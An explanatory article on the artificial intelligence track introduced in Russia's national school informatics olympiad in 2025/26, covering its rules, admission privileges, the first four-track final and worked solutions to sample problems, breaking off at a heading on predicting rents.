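# The artificial intelligence track in Russia's national informatics olympiad

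## The olympiad and its division into four tracks

The All-Russian school olympiad is a competition for school students that Russia's education ministry runs every year in 24 subjects. These include informatics, which covers programming and computing, as well as law, physical education and six foreign languages, each counted separately. More than 6.5 million students enter each year, according to ITMO (2026), a St Petersburg university that hosts part of the contest. Most go no further than the round at their own school. The few who win a diploma at the national final can enter a university without sitting its entrance exams.

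In the 2025/26 school year the ministry split the informatics olympiad into four separate contests, called tracks (in Russian, *profil*): programming, artificial intelligence, information security and robotics. The AI track was new, while the other three already existed in some form. The benefits to a student of choosing the AI track depend mostly on the olympiad's general rules.

### The four stages

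Russia's Ministry of Education (Минпросвещения России) set out those rules in a November 2020 order, *Об утверждении Порядка проведения всероссийской олимпиады школьников* (2020), which it amended in February 2025. The season runs from 1 September to 30 June, in four successive rounds.

| Stage | Grades | Must end by | Organiser | Authors of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 5–11 (from 4 in mathematics and Russian) | 1 November | Local education authority | Municipal commission for the subject |
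| Municipal | 7–11 | 25 December | Local education authority | Regional commission for the subject |
| Regional | 9–11 | 1 March | Regional education authority | Central commission for the subject |
| Final | 9–11 | 30 June | Education ministry | Central commission for the subject |

Each subject has a central commission, a national panel of at least ten specialists. The ministry appoints the members and must replace at least a third of them every three years. Andrey Stankevich, a dean at ITMO, heads the informatics commission. Because a single commission writes the regional problems and the ministry sets the timetable, students in different regions sit the same contest, and the ministry can compare their scores.

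Practice varies more in the early rounds. A region may have its regional commissions write both sets of problems, without using municipal ones. Sverdlovsk region, in the Urals, does this, according to *Итоги проведения всероссийской олимпиады школьников в Свердловской области в 2025/26 учебном году* (Антонова and Зимина, 2026), a statistical digest from the region's olympiad operator. Local organisers may also bring in outside bodies to write problems. In informatics and five other subjects, the school stage runs on the online platform of Sirius, a state-backed centre for gifted children.

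Students can also take a practice round, the invitational stage, in the May before the season it belongs to. It covers mathematics, informatics, physics, chemistry, biology and astronomy. The same team of experts writes the problems for this round and the school stage, according to a notice on the website of Турагская школа, *Объявлен старт пригласительного этапа Всероссийской олимпиады школьников 2025-2026 уч. года* (2025).

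Students may attempt the problems for an older grade, but they must then stay at that level. For example, a seventh-grader who gets through the school stage on ninth-grade problems must solve ninth-grade problems in every later round.

### How a student moves up

The organiser of the municipal stage sets the school-stage score needed to enter it, for each subject and grade, and the regional organiser does the same for entry to the regional stage. Each stage also readmits its own diploma holders from the previous year, both winners and lower-ranked prize-winners, if they are still at school.

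The ministry itself sets the threshold for the final. After the regional stage, it ranks entrants from the whole country by grade in each subject and sets a pass mark for each grade, aiming for roughly equal numbers of finalists from each. The central commission can propose departing from that principle. If several students tie across the cut-off, none of them qualifies, and the spare places go to the highest scorers in other grades. According to the list of orders in Антонова and Зимина, the ministry set the pass marks for the 2026 finals on 16 February and revised some of them on 3 April. The informatics final was due to end on 28 March, so the revision came too late to affect who sat it.

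A regional diploma therefore doesn't guarantee a place in the national round. ITMO describes regional winners and prize-winners as going on to that round, but under the order they do so only if they also reach the pass mark. Each region decides how many diplomas to award, so a student can hold one and still miss the pass mark.

A weakness of this arrangement is that regional juries mark the work that decides entry to a national final. As a check, the central commission has three days after a region publishes its marks to ask the ministry for permission to re-mark the scripts. The region must withhold its official results until the re-marking is finished.

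Under clauses that Минпросвещения России added in February 2025, a region where no student reaches the pass mark in a subject may send one student. Candidates must have scored at least half the pass mark for their grade. The region divides each candidate's score by that pass mark, multiplies by 100 and ranks candidates from all grades in a single list. For example, if the pass mark were 300 in grade 9 and 400 in grade 11, a ninth-grader with 210 points would rate 70 and an eleventh-grader with 240 would rate 60, so the ninth-grader would go despite the lower raw score. If the top student declines or falls ill, the place passes to the next on the list.

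This clause refers to a subject, although the same amendment divided informatics into four tracks. Read literally, it does not entitle a region to an extra place if the region has a qualifier in programming but none in the AI track, because someone from the region did reach a pass mark in informatics. The order does not specify whether the clause applies to each track separately.

### What a final diploma gives

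The main reward for winners and prize-winners of the final is admission without entrance exams to any degree programme that matches the profile of their olympiad. Article 71, part 4, of the federal law on education (No. 273-FZ) grants this right. *Информация о предоставляемых поступающим особых правах и преимуществах при приеме на обучение*, the 2026 admission notice of Тамбовский государственный университет имени Г.Р. Державина, a state university in Tambov, restates the provision. The right lasts for the four years after the year of the contest, so a diploma from spring 2026 is valid until 2030. A ninth-grader can therefore finish school before the right expires.

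The provision, as Tambov restates it, does not require a good mark in the state school-leaving exam to back up the diploma. This sets the state olympiad apart from the many contests on the science ministry's approved list, which universities and other bodies run. For those, a 2026 applicant to Siberian Federal University needs at least 75 points in a matching exam, according to the university's *Особые права и особые преимущества победителям и призерам заключительного этапа перечневых олимпиад*. By moving AI into the state olympiad, the ministry gave it the stronger of the two privileges.

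The ministry also limits the number of diplomas. Winners and prize-winners together may make up no more than 45 per cent of the students it invites to the final in a subject, and winners alone no more than 8 per cent. Students must score at least half the maximum marks to receive either diploma. A final with 1,000 invited students could thus produce at most 450 diplomas, up to 80 of them for winners, and a hard set of problems could bring the total well below that. The order also sets these limits by subject rather than by track, so the ministry can divide the informatics diplomas unevenly among the four tracks.

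The law does not specify which degree programmes correspond to which olympiad, and universities draw up their own tables. The division into tracks has begun to affect these tables. The most detailed example is the Higher School of Economics (HSE) table, *Соотнесение предметов, по которым проводятся всероссийская олимпиада школьников*. For its Applied Mathematics and Informatics programme in Moscow, HSE accepts 2026 informatics diplomas only from the programming and AI tracks. For Software Engineering, it accepts only those from the programming track. Both programmes still accept informatics diplomas from before 2026, when diplomas were not divided by track. Most of HSE's other programmes that accept informatics diplomas accept them from any track, including the programme in applied data analysis and artificial intelligence at its St Petersburg campus.

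An AI diploma therefore does not carry every admission privilege that a programming diploma does, but it still has some value for Software Engineering. HSE's table also lists a lesser privilege, under which a diploma counts as 100 points in an exam subject. For Software Engineering, the table lists that subject simply as informatics, so a finalist with an AI diploma would get full marks in informatics and compete on the remaining exams.

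Other universities have not drawn such distinctions. The AI faculty of Moscow State University (МГУ) accepts diplomas in mathematics or informatics without specifying a track, so on paper a robotics diploma is as good there as one in AI. Tambov matches informatics as a whole to a single programme, Applied Informatics, and matches the subject "technology" to none. Students of robotics and information security, whose contests used to belong to technology, therefore benefit from the change, because they can now earn an informatics diploma that gets them into the Tambov programme.

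Students who get no further than the regional stage can still earn extra points for university admission. ITMO adds seven points to the admission score of an applicant with a regional diploma. This is a modest bonus beside exams worth up to 100 points each, though it could decide a place in a close competition. It is also near the top of what comparable universities allow. HSE's *Учет индивидуальных достижений поступающих на обучение по образовательным программам высшего образования* caps all extra points for personal achievements at ten in 2026. In 2025, HSE's scale varied with the programme and the subject. For the mathematics degree, it gave ten points to an eleventh-grader who had won the regional stage in mathematics, and three for a regional diploma in informatics.

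### From one contest to four

The ministry split informatics into four tracks by order No. 121 of 18 February 2025, the same amendment that created the regional place. A new clause, effective from 1 July 2025, lists the four tracks and leaves technology with two, one for home culture and design and the other for engineering and technical creativity.

Three of the tracks largely continue existing competitions. Programming is the old informatics olympiad under a new name, as Pasechnik explains in *Об изменениях в проведении олимпиады по информатике*, a notice to schools about the new season. Pupils in grades 5 to 8 who can already program and have a chance at the municipal stage are still advised to take the ninth-grade problems from the start. Robotics and information security came from the technology olympiad. Robotics kept its format of theory, practical work and a project at the municipal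 stage, but its school stage in Pasechnik's area was reduced to a theory paper because the organisers could not give every school equal equipment.

The AI track had no predecessor within the olympiad. It combines mathematics, data analysis and machine learning with ordinary programming, and like the other tracks, it has separate school-stage contests for three age groups, according to the student instructions on olympmo.ru.

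Finalists who earned diplomas the previous year normally return without having to qualify. For the first season, the ministry's amended order sent diploma holders from the old informatics olympiad to the programming final, and those from the robotics and information security tracks of the technology olympiad to the tracks of the same name. The AI track had no predecessor, so everyone in its final had to earn a place that year, through the pass mark or as a region's single nominee.

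The ministry allows a student to compete in only one informatics track, even though the four school-stage contests take place on different days. Pasechnik asked schools to make this clear to pupils when they signed up, and attributed the rule to a ministry instruction. The rule comes from a ministry letter rather than the order itself. Antonova and Zimina list the letter, No. 03-1763, as a clarification about taking part in subjects that have tracks. It is dated 11 September 2025, ten days into the season.

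The rule most affects students who are good at both programming and AI, which overlap heavily. They have to commit in the autumn, before they have seen how they compare with anyone outside their school. Programming was the safe choice for a student who won an informatics diploma in 2025 and still had a year of school left, because that student already had a place in the programming final. Trying AI would presumably have meant giving up that place for a contest with no past papers of its own. Under HSE's table, programming also has an advantage, since a programming diploma counts for both of the degrees where HSE distinguishes between tracks. It is unknown how many strong programmers stayed in their track for these reasons, but the incentives in the first year favoured programming.

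The ministry's reasons for wanting an AI track are harder to document, because the order lists the tracks and the date without explanation. One of the olympiad's stated purposes is to select national teams for international school olympiads. An AI contest could serve that purpose, but the ministry did not make that connection in the order. In May 2026, more than a year after the ministry created the track, the education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, called it one of the most in-demand in the informatics olympiad, as www1.ru's *Neural Networks in Textbooks* (2026) reports. He was explaining the decision to add an AI specialisation to advanced informatics in schools from September 2026, and his remark describes how the track had fared rather than why the ministry created it.

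In AI the contest came a year before the school specialisation, which is unusual for this olympiad. Under its rules, problem setters are supposed to draw on the school standards and advanced school courses. Students in the first season had to find preparation where they could. In the notice to schools, Pasechnik admitted that not every school could prepare its pupils for all four tracks. She wrote that the point of an olympiad was to find able students, who might be studying one of these fields on their own.

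## The first final with four tracks, spring 2026

The ministry first held a final with all four informatics tracks in spring 2026. Attendance figures range from about 1,230 to 1,250 students. By either figure, informatics accounted for roughly one in seven entries to that year's national finals, although it is one of 24 subjects.

### Dates and place

The ministry spreads the finals over several weeks and many regions. In 2026 they ran from 14 March to 4 May, according to Антонова and Зимина. The ministry set the dates and places for each subject in order No. 823 of 19 November 2025. ITMO listed the ecology final in Vologda from 28 March to 2 April and the physics final in the Yamalo-Nenets region of northern Siberia from 5 to 11 April.

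ITMO announced that the informatics final would be held in Moscow from 22 to 28 March, but did not name a host institution. Some accounts instead date the final to April, which is also within the national season. The March dates are better supported, because ITMO gave exact days and one of its deans heads the commission that writes the problems. However, ITMO published them before the event, so they would not reflect a later postponement. For the next contest, Russia's Ministry of Education has scheduled the information security and robotics finals for 23 to 30 April 2027, also in Moscow.

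The ministry revised the pass marks on 3 April, but the title of the revising order, No. 235, does not identify the subjects. The revision came too late for a final in March, but it could have let more students into one held later in April. The March dates therefore make it unlikely that the revision concerned informatics, but they do not rule it out.

The four contests had different problems, so scores cannot be compared directly between tracks. If each track and grade had its own pass mark, informatics would need twelve. It is unclear how the pass marks for AI compared with those for programming, or whether the first AI finalists had an easier or harder route to the final.

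### Format and jury

The tracks also differed in what students had to do before they arrived. For the project round, a specification from Russia's Ministry of Education dated 9 February 2026 required each robotics finalist to design, build and bring a robotic device that draws images on a flat surface. During the round, students had to modify their devices within set limits and show in trials that they worked.

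In Moscow's regional stage in January, the robotics contest had a written theory round and a practical round as well as the project round. Russia's Ministry of Education set separate problems for grades 9, 10 and 11 and ranked each grade separately. The final kept the project round and may well have kept the other two, but it is unclear how many rounds each of the four tracks had.

Juries for the finals can include teachers, academics and other specialists, as well as adults who won international olympiads as students or earned diplomas at earlier state finals in the same subject. The AI track had no former contestants in its first year, but the rule refers to the subject rather than the track, so people with diplomas from earlier informatics finals could judge it.

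The jury marks the work, goes through the problems and their solutions, and shows students their marked papers. It then ranks the students, taking account of any successful appeals, and awards diplomas within the ministry's limits.

### The size of the final

The small gap between the two attendance figures may exist because one counts invited students and the other counts those who came. In Sverdlovsk region, five of the 151 students invited to finals across all subjects declined. If students declined informatics invitations at the same rate, about 40 of 1,250 would have stayed away, which is twice the gap. Rounding could also account for part of the difference. Neither explanation has been confirmed, so a range is safer than a single number.

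Антонова and Зимина report 8,386 finalists and 9,208 entries across all subjects, because some students reached the final in more than one subject. They say one in nine competed in two subjects, although their totals imply about one in ten. In informatics, each finalist has only one entry because nobody can enter two tracks.

The informatics final was more than three times the size of the average subject's final, which had about 384 entries, and about two and a half times the size of the biology final, which had 487 students. But informatics now contained four contests, which averaged about 310 students each, slightly fewer than the average of about 350 for the other 23 subjects.

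The education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, said that more than 8.1 million students took part in the school stage in 2025/26, with about 25 million entries across all subjects. Roughly one student in 970 reached a final.

Robotics and information security moved from technology to informatics, so a comparison with the 2025 informatics final has to allow for the students who came with them. In Sverdlovsk, invitations to the informatics final rose from 19 in 2025 to 39 in 2026, while invitations to the technology final fell from five to two. The move can therefore explain only a small part of the region's growth. However, Sverdlovsk is strong in informatics, and the national increase may have been different.

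### Where the finalists came from

Moscow sent far more students to the finals than any other region. The ministry's ranking, which Антонова and Зимина reproduce, covers all 24 subjects. It labels its figures as people, but they appear to be entries, because it lists 141 for Sverdlovsk, whose 134 students made 141 entries. The nine regions below were in the top ten for both entries and diplomas.

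| Region | Entries | Diplomas | Diplomas per 100 entries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moscow | 3,788 | 1,972 | 52 |
| Moscow region | 1,116 | 578 | 52 |
| Tatarstan | 563 | 269 | 48 |
| St Petersburg | 519 | 344 | 66 |
| Bashkortostan | 193 | 78 | 40 |
| Sverdlovsk region | 141 | 63 | 45 |
| Chelyabinsk region | 141 | 64 | 45 |
| Novosibirsk region | 104 | 55 | 53 |
| Krasnodar region | 101 | 50 | 50 |

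Moscow supplied 41 per cent of all entries, or 53 per cent together with its surrounding region. Moscow leads mainly because it gets more students into the finals. Its finalists win diplomas at the same rate as those from the surrounding region and less often than those from St Petersburg.

Part of Moscow's total comes from students who qualified elsewhere. Антонова and Зимина describe a continuing problem for Sverdlovsk and other strong regions, where some students earn a place in the final and then move to schools in Moscow or the surrounding region before competing. Five of the 151 students invited from Sverdlovsk in 2026 competed for another region. If other regions lose students at a similar rate, transfers would explain only a small part of Moscow's lead.

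The national ranking does not separate informatics from other subjects, so it is a poor guide to where the AI finalists came from. If Moscow's share in informatics had matched its overall share, it would have sent about 510 students to the informatics final. But a region's share can vary greatly by subject. Sverdlovsk supplied 1.5 per cent of entries overall and about 3 per cent in informatics, where it had 38 finalists.

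### Diplomas and university places

The ministry limits diplomas to 45 per cent of participants, so a final with 1,250 invited students could produce up to 562, including up to 100 for winners. With 1,230 invited, the limits would be 553 and 98. The same rule would allow about 219 diplomas in biology. The actual number in informatics depends on how many students scored at least half marks, and it is unclear how the diplomas were divided among the four tracks. Sverdlovsk's informatics finalists won 18 diplomas, a rate of 47 per cent, so the problems were not hard enough to make diplomas scarce in that region.

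If informatics had grown nationally at the rate it did in Sverdlovsk, the 2025 final would have had about 600 students, and the larger 2026 final could have produced nearly 300 more diplomas. This is a rough illustration because it relies on a single region.

Fewer students would gain a new route into university than would receive the extra informatics diplomas, because those in robotics and information security could already earn diplomas in technology, although fewer degree programmes may have accepted those diplomas. The AI track is the clearest addition. If it had a quarter of the finalists and the same share of the diplomas, that would be up to about 140 diplomas.

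Not all of those diplomas would lead to admissions in 2026, because only the eleventh-graders were finishing school. If diplomas were spread evenly across the grades, at most about 190 informatics diploma holders could have used them that summer. Younger students can use theirs later, and some will win another before they apply. Others may hold diplomas in two subjects, such as mathematics and informatics, but each student can take only one university place.

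## The problems set in the AI track

The first season's problems covered all three parts of the AI track: mathematics, data analysis with machine learning (in which a program works out a rule from examples), and general programming. Pasechnik had told schools to expect Python in the data problems and a choice of languages, such as Python, C++, Pascal, Java and C#, in the programming problems. Much of the early material was ordinary olympiad mathematics with a story about AI, and in Moscow a student in grades 9 to 11 could get full marks at the school stage without training a model.

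### Puzzles for younger students

Moscow's invitational paper for grades 4 and 5 had six problems worth 12 points each, according to the published solutions, *Разбор заданий пригласительного этапа ВсОШ по информатике* (2026). In the first, three AI models answer 40 yes-or-no questions, and a fourth model gives the majority's answer to each. All four agree on "no" for exactly 10 questions and on "yes" for exactly 12. The fourth model answers "yes" to 15. Students have to find how many questions get a "no" from exactly one model.

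If the fourth model answers "no", at least two of the others did too, so at least three models answered "no". The questions with exactly one "no" must therefore be among the 15 where the fourth model answers "yes". All the models agree on 12 of these. On the other three, the vote was two to one, so exactly one model answered "no", and the answer is 3. A student doesn't need the total of 40 or the 10 unanimous "no" answers.

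A ten-year-old could solve this problem without knowing that engineers combine models by majority vote. Three more of the six problems have even less to do with AI. One is an arithmetic problem in which AI is only the setting. A boy sends a model either three or five queries on each day of April, 126 in all, and students must work out on how many days he sent three (the answer is 12).

The remaining two problems are about judging a model. In one, a crude program labels a Russian noun feminine if it contains the letter "а" or ends in a soft sign, and students count its mistakes on a list of 12 nouns. It gets six wrong, including *папа* (dad) and *король* (king). In the other, a model looks at 20 photographs, six of which show a cat. It finds two of the cats, misses four and makes no mistakes on the other 14 pictures. Students then calculate two standard measures:

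- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here 16 out of 20, or 0.8.
- Recall is the share of the real cats that the model found, here two out of six, or 0.33.

The invitational paper for grades 6 and 7 reverses the cat problem. Half the model's answers for 20 photographs are missing, and students must work them out from its accuracy of 80 per cent and recall of 40 per cent. The accuracy means that the model made four mistakes. The recall means that it found two in every five cats, so the number of cats is a multiple of five. With ten cats it would have missed six, more than the four mistakes it made, so there are five cats, of which it found two and missed three. Its fourth mistake was to label a photograph without a cat as a cat. Students enter these counts in a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's predictions with the true classes.

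Most of the other problems for this age group are arithmetic or logic. In one, a robot has a scanner for colour and a scanner for shape, each 50 per cent accurate at first, and it identifies a part correctly only if both are right. Raising a scanner's accuracy by ten percentage points takes one gear the first time, then three, five and seven, and students have 13 gears to use. The best plan is to use nine on one scanner and four on the other, which raises them to 80 and 70 per cent and gives an overall accuracy of 56 per cent.

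Sirius also ran an invitational round in the AI track on 19 and 20 May 2026. The youngest group had 90 minutes and the two older groups had 120 (Foundation «Talent and success», *ICT*, 2026). Students in grade 6 and above needed a computer with a spreadsheet editor and a programming environment.

### The school stage in Moscow

Moscow's school-stage paper for grades 9 to 11 had eight problems worth 112 points, according to *Разбор заданий школьного этапа ВсОШ 2025/26 по искусственному интеллекту 9-11 классы*. The Engineering Lyceum of Novosibirsk State Technical University reported maximum scores of 112 for grades 9 to 11, 100 for grades 7 and 8, and 84 for grades 5 and 6.

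Four of the Moscow problems, worth 48 points, are mathematics. In one, a "cluster" is a group of numbers whose differences are all divisible by k, and contestants must find which values of k split nine given numbers into exactly two clusters. This is a question about remainders and has little to do with clustering in data analysis. In another, contestants must find the size of a training set from a ratio of two probabilities, which they can do by counting groups of four.

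The most interesting of the four is about a loss function, a number that measures how wrong a model is. Training a model means looking for the settings that make its loss as small as possible. In this problem the model has two settings, x and y, and its loss is

L(x, y) = x⁴ + y² + 2x²y + 4y + 6x² − 4x + 14.

Software would usually approach the minimum by many small steps. Here students can find it exactly by completing squares:

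L(x, y) = (y + x² + 2)² + 2(x − 1)² + 8.

Neither square can be negative, so the minimum loss is 8, reached when x = 1 and y = −3. The problem uses an idea from machine learning but can be solved with school algebra.

Two problems, worth 24 points, deal with data and models. In one, 10 of 100 lemurs belong to a rare pink kind. Model A labels every animal ordinary, model B labels every animal pink, and models C and D use both labels. Students find the best model by each of five measures, four of which are in the table. Precision is the share of the model's "pink" labels that are right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of pink lemurs and the share of ordinary lemurs that the model labels correctly.

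| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: all ordinary | 0.90 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.50 |
| B: all pink | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Model A has the highest accuracy, although it never finds a pink lemur. It is well known in machine learning that accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare, and the problem is a good way to teach this. The arithmetic is easy and the problem statement gives the formulas, so a student new to these measures could still get full marks.

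For the other data problem, students downloaded a table of 100 pictures, each with its correct class (dog or cat) and the answers of three models. They had to combine the answers with weights of 2, 1 and 3, choose "cat" when the weighted sum reached 3, and count how often the result was right. With these weights, the result is "cat" whenever the third model or both of the others choose it. The answer to the problem is 69, and the published solution needs only three columns of spreadsheet formulas and a sum.

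The other two problems are programming tasks worth the remaining 40 points. In one, students had to add up the time between entries in a training log. In the other, they had to count the leaves still reachable in a decision tree after two of its branches are blocked. For a tree of depth n with blocks at levels a and b, the count is 2^n − 2^(n−a) − 2^(n−b), and the published program has three lines.

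### The municipal stage

Moscow's municipal paper for grades 9 to 11 was worth 600 points. Its first problem, worth 100, also combines an AI story with school mathematics. According to *Разбор заданий муниципального этапа ВсОШ 2025/26 по искусственному интеллекту 9-11 классы*, a student photographs the expression a^b, but a chatbot misreads it as a × b and gives an answer that is 110 too low. Since both a^b and ab are multiples of a, a must divide 110. Trying the divisors gives a = 5 and b = 3, so the chatbot answered 15 instead of 125.

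In Sverdlovsk region, students in grades 9 to 11 had three hours for seven problems. In the first, "Convolution filter", students must calculate (A·B)·F from a 3×2 matrix of data A, a 2×3 matrix of features B and a 3×3 "convolution filter" F. The problem involves no convolution, only matrix multiplication, and the statement includes instructions for this.

The two operations give different results. To multiply matrices, one combines each row of the first with each column of the second. In a convolution, as neural networks use it, the filter slides across a grid of numbers. At each position the program multiplies every filter entry by the number underneath it and adds up the products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and B has the rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Then A·B has the rows

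(1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 3).

Let every row of F be (1, 0, −1), a simple filter for detecting vertical edges in a picture. The matrix product (A·B)·F is another 3×3 matrix, with the rows

(3, 0, −3), (4, 0, −4), (7, 0, −7).

In a convolution, a 3×3 filter fits over a 3×3 grid in only one position, so the result is a single number, the first column of A·B minus the third, or 2 − 6 = −4. (Mathematicians rotate the filter by 180 degrees first, which would give 4.) Students would learn something false about convolution from this problem.

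The next two Sverdlovsk problems are short exercises in counting and probability. The first is to count the six-layer neural networks that can be built from three types of layer, with no two adjacent layers of the same type and at least one convolutional and one normalising layer. There are 3 × 2^5 = 96 sequences without identical neighbours. Two have no convolutional layer and two have no normalising layer, which leaves 92. In the second problem, three independent models each predict class 1 with probability 0.7, so the majority predicts class 1 with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784.

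Two programming problems follow. In one, students count the words spoken in a shop where smart speakers of two brands keep activating each other. In the other, they find which delivery robot will return to the warehouse first after a cake arrives.

#### A faulty logger and a weather forecast

The last two Sverdlovsk problems use data. In the first, students receive 50 rows of readings from five loggers that record the same server delay. They must find the share of rows in which all five readings lie within 5 milliseconds of each other, identify the logger that most often gives an outlier, and calculate that logger's mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between its reading and the median of each row.

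Thirty-three of the 50 rows pass the first test. Eight rows contain an outlier, and four of those rows come from logger 5. Those four outliers account for nearly all of logger 5's mean absolute error of about 40 milliseconds.

The wording, however, is careless. The statement gives the file's length as 50 rows in one place and 200 in another. More seriously, students are told to look for values far from the row's median, but the definition in brackets treats a value as abnormal if it differs from the *mean* by more than 50 milliseconds. One extreme reading can shift the mean a long way. In the first row, logger 5 recorded 689 and the others about 100, so the mean is 219 and all five readings count as abnormal. The setters presumably wanted logger 5 as the answer, but under the bracketed definition it has only six abnormal values in the whole file, while loggers 3 and 4 tie for first place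 with seven each.

The final problem is the only one of the seven that requires a predictive model. Students receive past measurements of humidity, wind speed, cloud cover and daytime temperature, and must forecast the temperature for two new sets of conditions. Fitting a straight-line formula in a spreadsheet would be a reasonable approach. The problem statement does not specify how close the forecasts must be.

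#### Scoring and equipment in Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk students could make up to 20 submissions during the round. The testing system showed the score after each one and kept the best result for each problem, according to *Памятка участника*, the guide for participants. The organisers opened a practice round more than three weeks beforehand so students could get used to the system. They checked solutions for copying and the use of AI, and disqualified students for either.

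The scoring system favours experiment. A student unsure whether the answer to the layer problem was 92 or 94 could try one, see the score and then try the other. However, a program that prints a phrase such as "The answer is" before the number gets no points.

The hardware requirements were low. The region's equipment list asks for a processor with at least two cores running at 1.5 GHz, 4 GB of memory and 1 GB of free disk space. It does not call for a graphics processor, which people normally use to train large neural networks. The required software was:

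| Purpose | Programs |
|---|---|
| C++ | Visual Studio, CLion, Code::Blocks |
| C# | Visual Studio, Rider |
| Pascal | PascalABC.NET, Free Pascal |
| Java | IntelliJ IDEA |
| Python | PyCharm, IDLE |
| Spreadsheets | LibreOffice |

The list includes none of the Python libraries that data analysts rely on, such as pandas for tables or scikit-learn for standard models. Schools also had to block every website except the testing system and the region's olympiad site, so students could not download the libraries during the round. Unless a school had installed them in advance, its students had to do the data problems in a spreadsheet or write the methods themselves, which was manageable for these two problems.

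### The first regional round

The regional stage had two rounds. In the first, on 17 January 2026, students in grades 9 to 11 had eight problems to solve, worth 50 points each. *Всероссийская олимпиада школьников по информатике 2025–2026, Региональный этап, 9–11 класс* (2026) contains all eight in full.

Problem A is a math problem that involves no AI. Someone writes down 100 natural numbers. The second is 1, and each number from the third on is the sum of all the numbers before it. The person then erases the first number. One of the remaining numbers is 123456123456123456. Students must find every possible value of the erased number.

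Let the erased number be a. The third number is a + 1. The fourth is a + 1 + (a + 1) = 2(a + 1), and the fifth is 4(a + 1). Each further number is double the one before, because it equals that number plus everything that came earlier, and those earlier numbers add up to the same amount. For k of 3 or more, the k-th number is therefore

2^(k−3) × (a + 1).

The large number must have this form, since the second number is only 1. So a + 1 is the large number divided by some power of two, and the number of answers depends on how many times the large number can be halved. The large number equals 123456 × 1000001000001. The second factor is odd, and 123456 = 2^6 × 1929, where 1929 is also odd, so the large number can be halved at most six times. Counting the case with no halving, there are seven answers.

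| Place of the large number in the row | Erased number |
|---:|---:|
| 9th | 1929001929001928 |
| 8th | 3858003858003857 |
| 7th | 7716007716007715 |
| 6th | 15432015432015431 |
| 5th | 30864030864030863 |
| 4th | 61728061728061727 |
| 3rd | 123456123456123455 |

Students had to enter all seven numbers in increasing order. Only an exact match earned the 50 points, so a student who understood the whole argument but forgot the case with no halving got zero. A spreadsheet could give a wrong answer here too, because it normally keeps only about 15 significant digits.

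For this problem, as for six of the other seven, students had ten attempts. The system counted the last one and hid the results until the round was over, so the extra attempts did not help with guessing, though they would have in Sverdlovsk. They only let students correct mistakes they had noticed themselves, and anyone who replaced a right answer with a wrong one lost the points.

#### Neural networks without the network

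Problem B comes closer to machine learning. A neural network turns the two coordinates of a point into the red, green and blue values of a pixel. Neural networks normally alternate matrix multiplications with non-linear steps and also add constants, but the boy who built this one forgot the non-linear steps and the constants. At the end, the program replaces any negative value with 0 and any above 255 with 255. The point (−2, 3) gives the colour (60, 40, 100), and (1, 3) gives (200, 50, 80). Contestants must find the colour for (−7, 6).

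The network has layers of 256, 128 and 64 numbers, and the statement doesn't reveal any of the weights. None of that matters, because a chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. If one input is a combination of two others, its output is the same combination of their outputs. Here

(−7, 6) = 3 × (−2, 3) − (1, 3).

Both known colours lie strictly between 0 and 255, so the final step did not change them. The raw output is 3 × (60, 40, 100) − (200, 50, 80) = (−20, 70, 220), which the final step turns into (0, 70, 220). A student who has studied neural networks will know at once why the missing steps matter, but knowing about vectors is enough to solve the problem.

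Problem F is titled "NLP", for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Letters are added one at a time to the word DS, and the probabilities for each new letter depend only on the letter before it. For example, L or N follows M with equal probability. Students must find the expected number of added letters until ML appears. They can write an equation for the expected wait from each possible last letter and solve the equations together. The answer is 14.42. Early statistical models of language also made each letter depend on the last, but the method for solving the problem is standard probability theory.

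Problem C is a mathematics problem with no AI story. Ten numbers lie between 0 and 1, at least 0.01 apart, and every interval of length 0.25 within that range contains at least one of them. Students must find the largest possible gap between the mean and the median. The gap is largest when six numbers are packed together at 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and the other four are spread out as far as the rule allows, at 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 1. The mean is then 0.28 and the median 0.045, a difference of 0.235.

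In problem G, jobs of equal length run on a server that can handle two at once, and students count the ways to choose jobs that do not overlap. The number of ways, plus one, is a product of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two). Students had to list all the possible values between 1,500 and 2,025, which is much easier with a short program. In problem E, a geometry problem, a line through the centre of a two-coloured rectangle serves as a classifier, and students find the largest share of the area that it can label correctly. It was the only one of the seven typed-answer problems with partial credit, giving 25 points for two correct pictures out of three.

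Problem D requires fitting a very small model. Students see 14 points on a graph and must find the straight line with the lowest mean absolute error (MAE). At least one best line passes through two or more of the points, unless they all have the same horizontal coordinate. A program can therefore try all 91 pairs of points and keep the best line.

#### The lonely circle

Problem H was the only one that required students to submit a program. The program receives up to 100,000 points, each belonging to one of two classes, and must find a circle with all the points of one class inside it and all those of the other outside. Such a circle is guaranteed to exist.

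The statement includes ready-made Python code for a support vector machine, a standard method that separates two classes with a straight line. A line won't do here. But a student can give the method a third number for each point, z = x² + y². A point lies inside a circle with centre (p, q) and radius R when

z − 2px − 2qy + p² + q² − R² < 0.

The left-hand side is linear in x, y and z, so the circle in two dimensions becomes a plane in three. If the method finds a separating plane ux + vy + wz + c = 0 with w positive and the inside points on the negative side, then p = −u/(2w), q = −v/(2w) and R² = p² + q² − c/w. Adding features so that a simple model can separate the classes is a central idea in machine learning, and this problem uses it most directly of the eight. The problem can also be solved by pure geometry.

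The program had 10 seconds and 64 MB of memory. Coordinates could be as large as a billion, so rounding errors were a danger. Each test passed earned one point, up to 50. Students could see their results during the round and had 100 attempts, though again the last one counted.

### The second regional round

The second round was quite different, with four problems that all involve data files. The organisers published *Разбор второго тура Регионального этапа ВсОШ по ИИ 2025/2026*, a set of worked solutions in Python.

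Problem A involves data analysis but no model training. Students receive a table of 500 products in an online shop and a list of pairs that customers viewed together. They answer questions such as which laptop brand has the highest average price. The hardest question is a standard exercise in graph algorithms. Students treat the pairs as links, divide the products into connected groups, and count the groups that contain both a phone and an accessory, of which there are 11.

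#### Predicting rents

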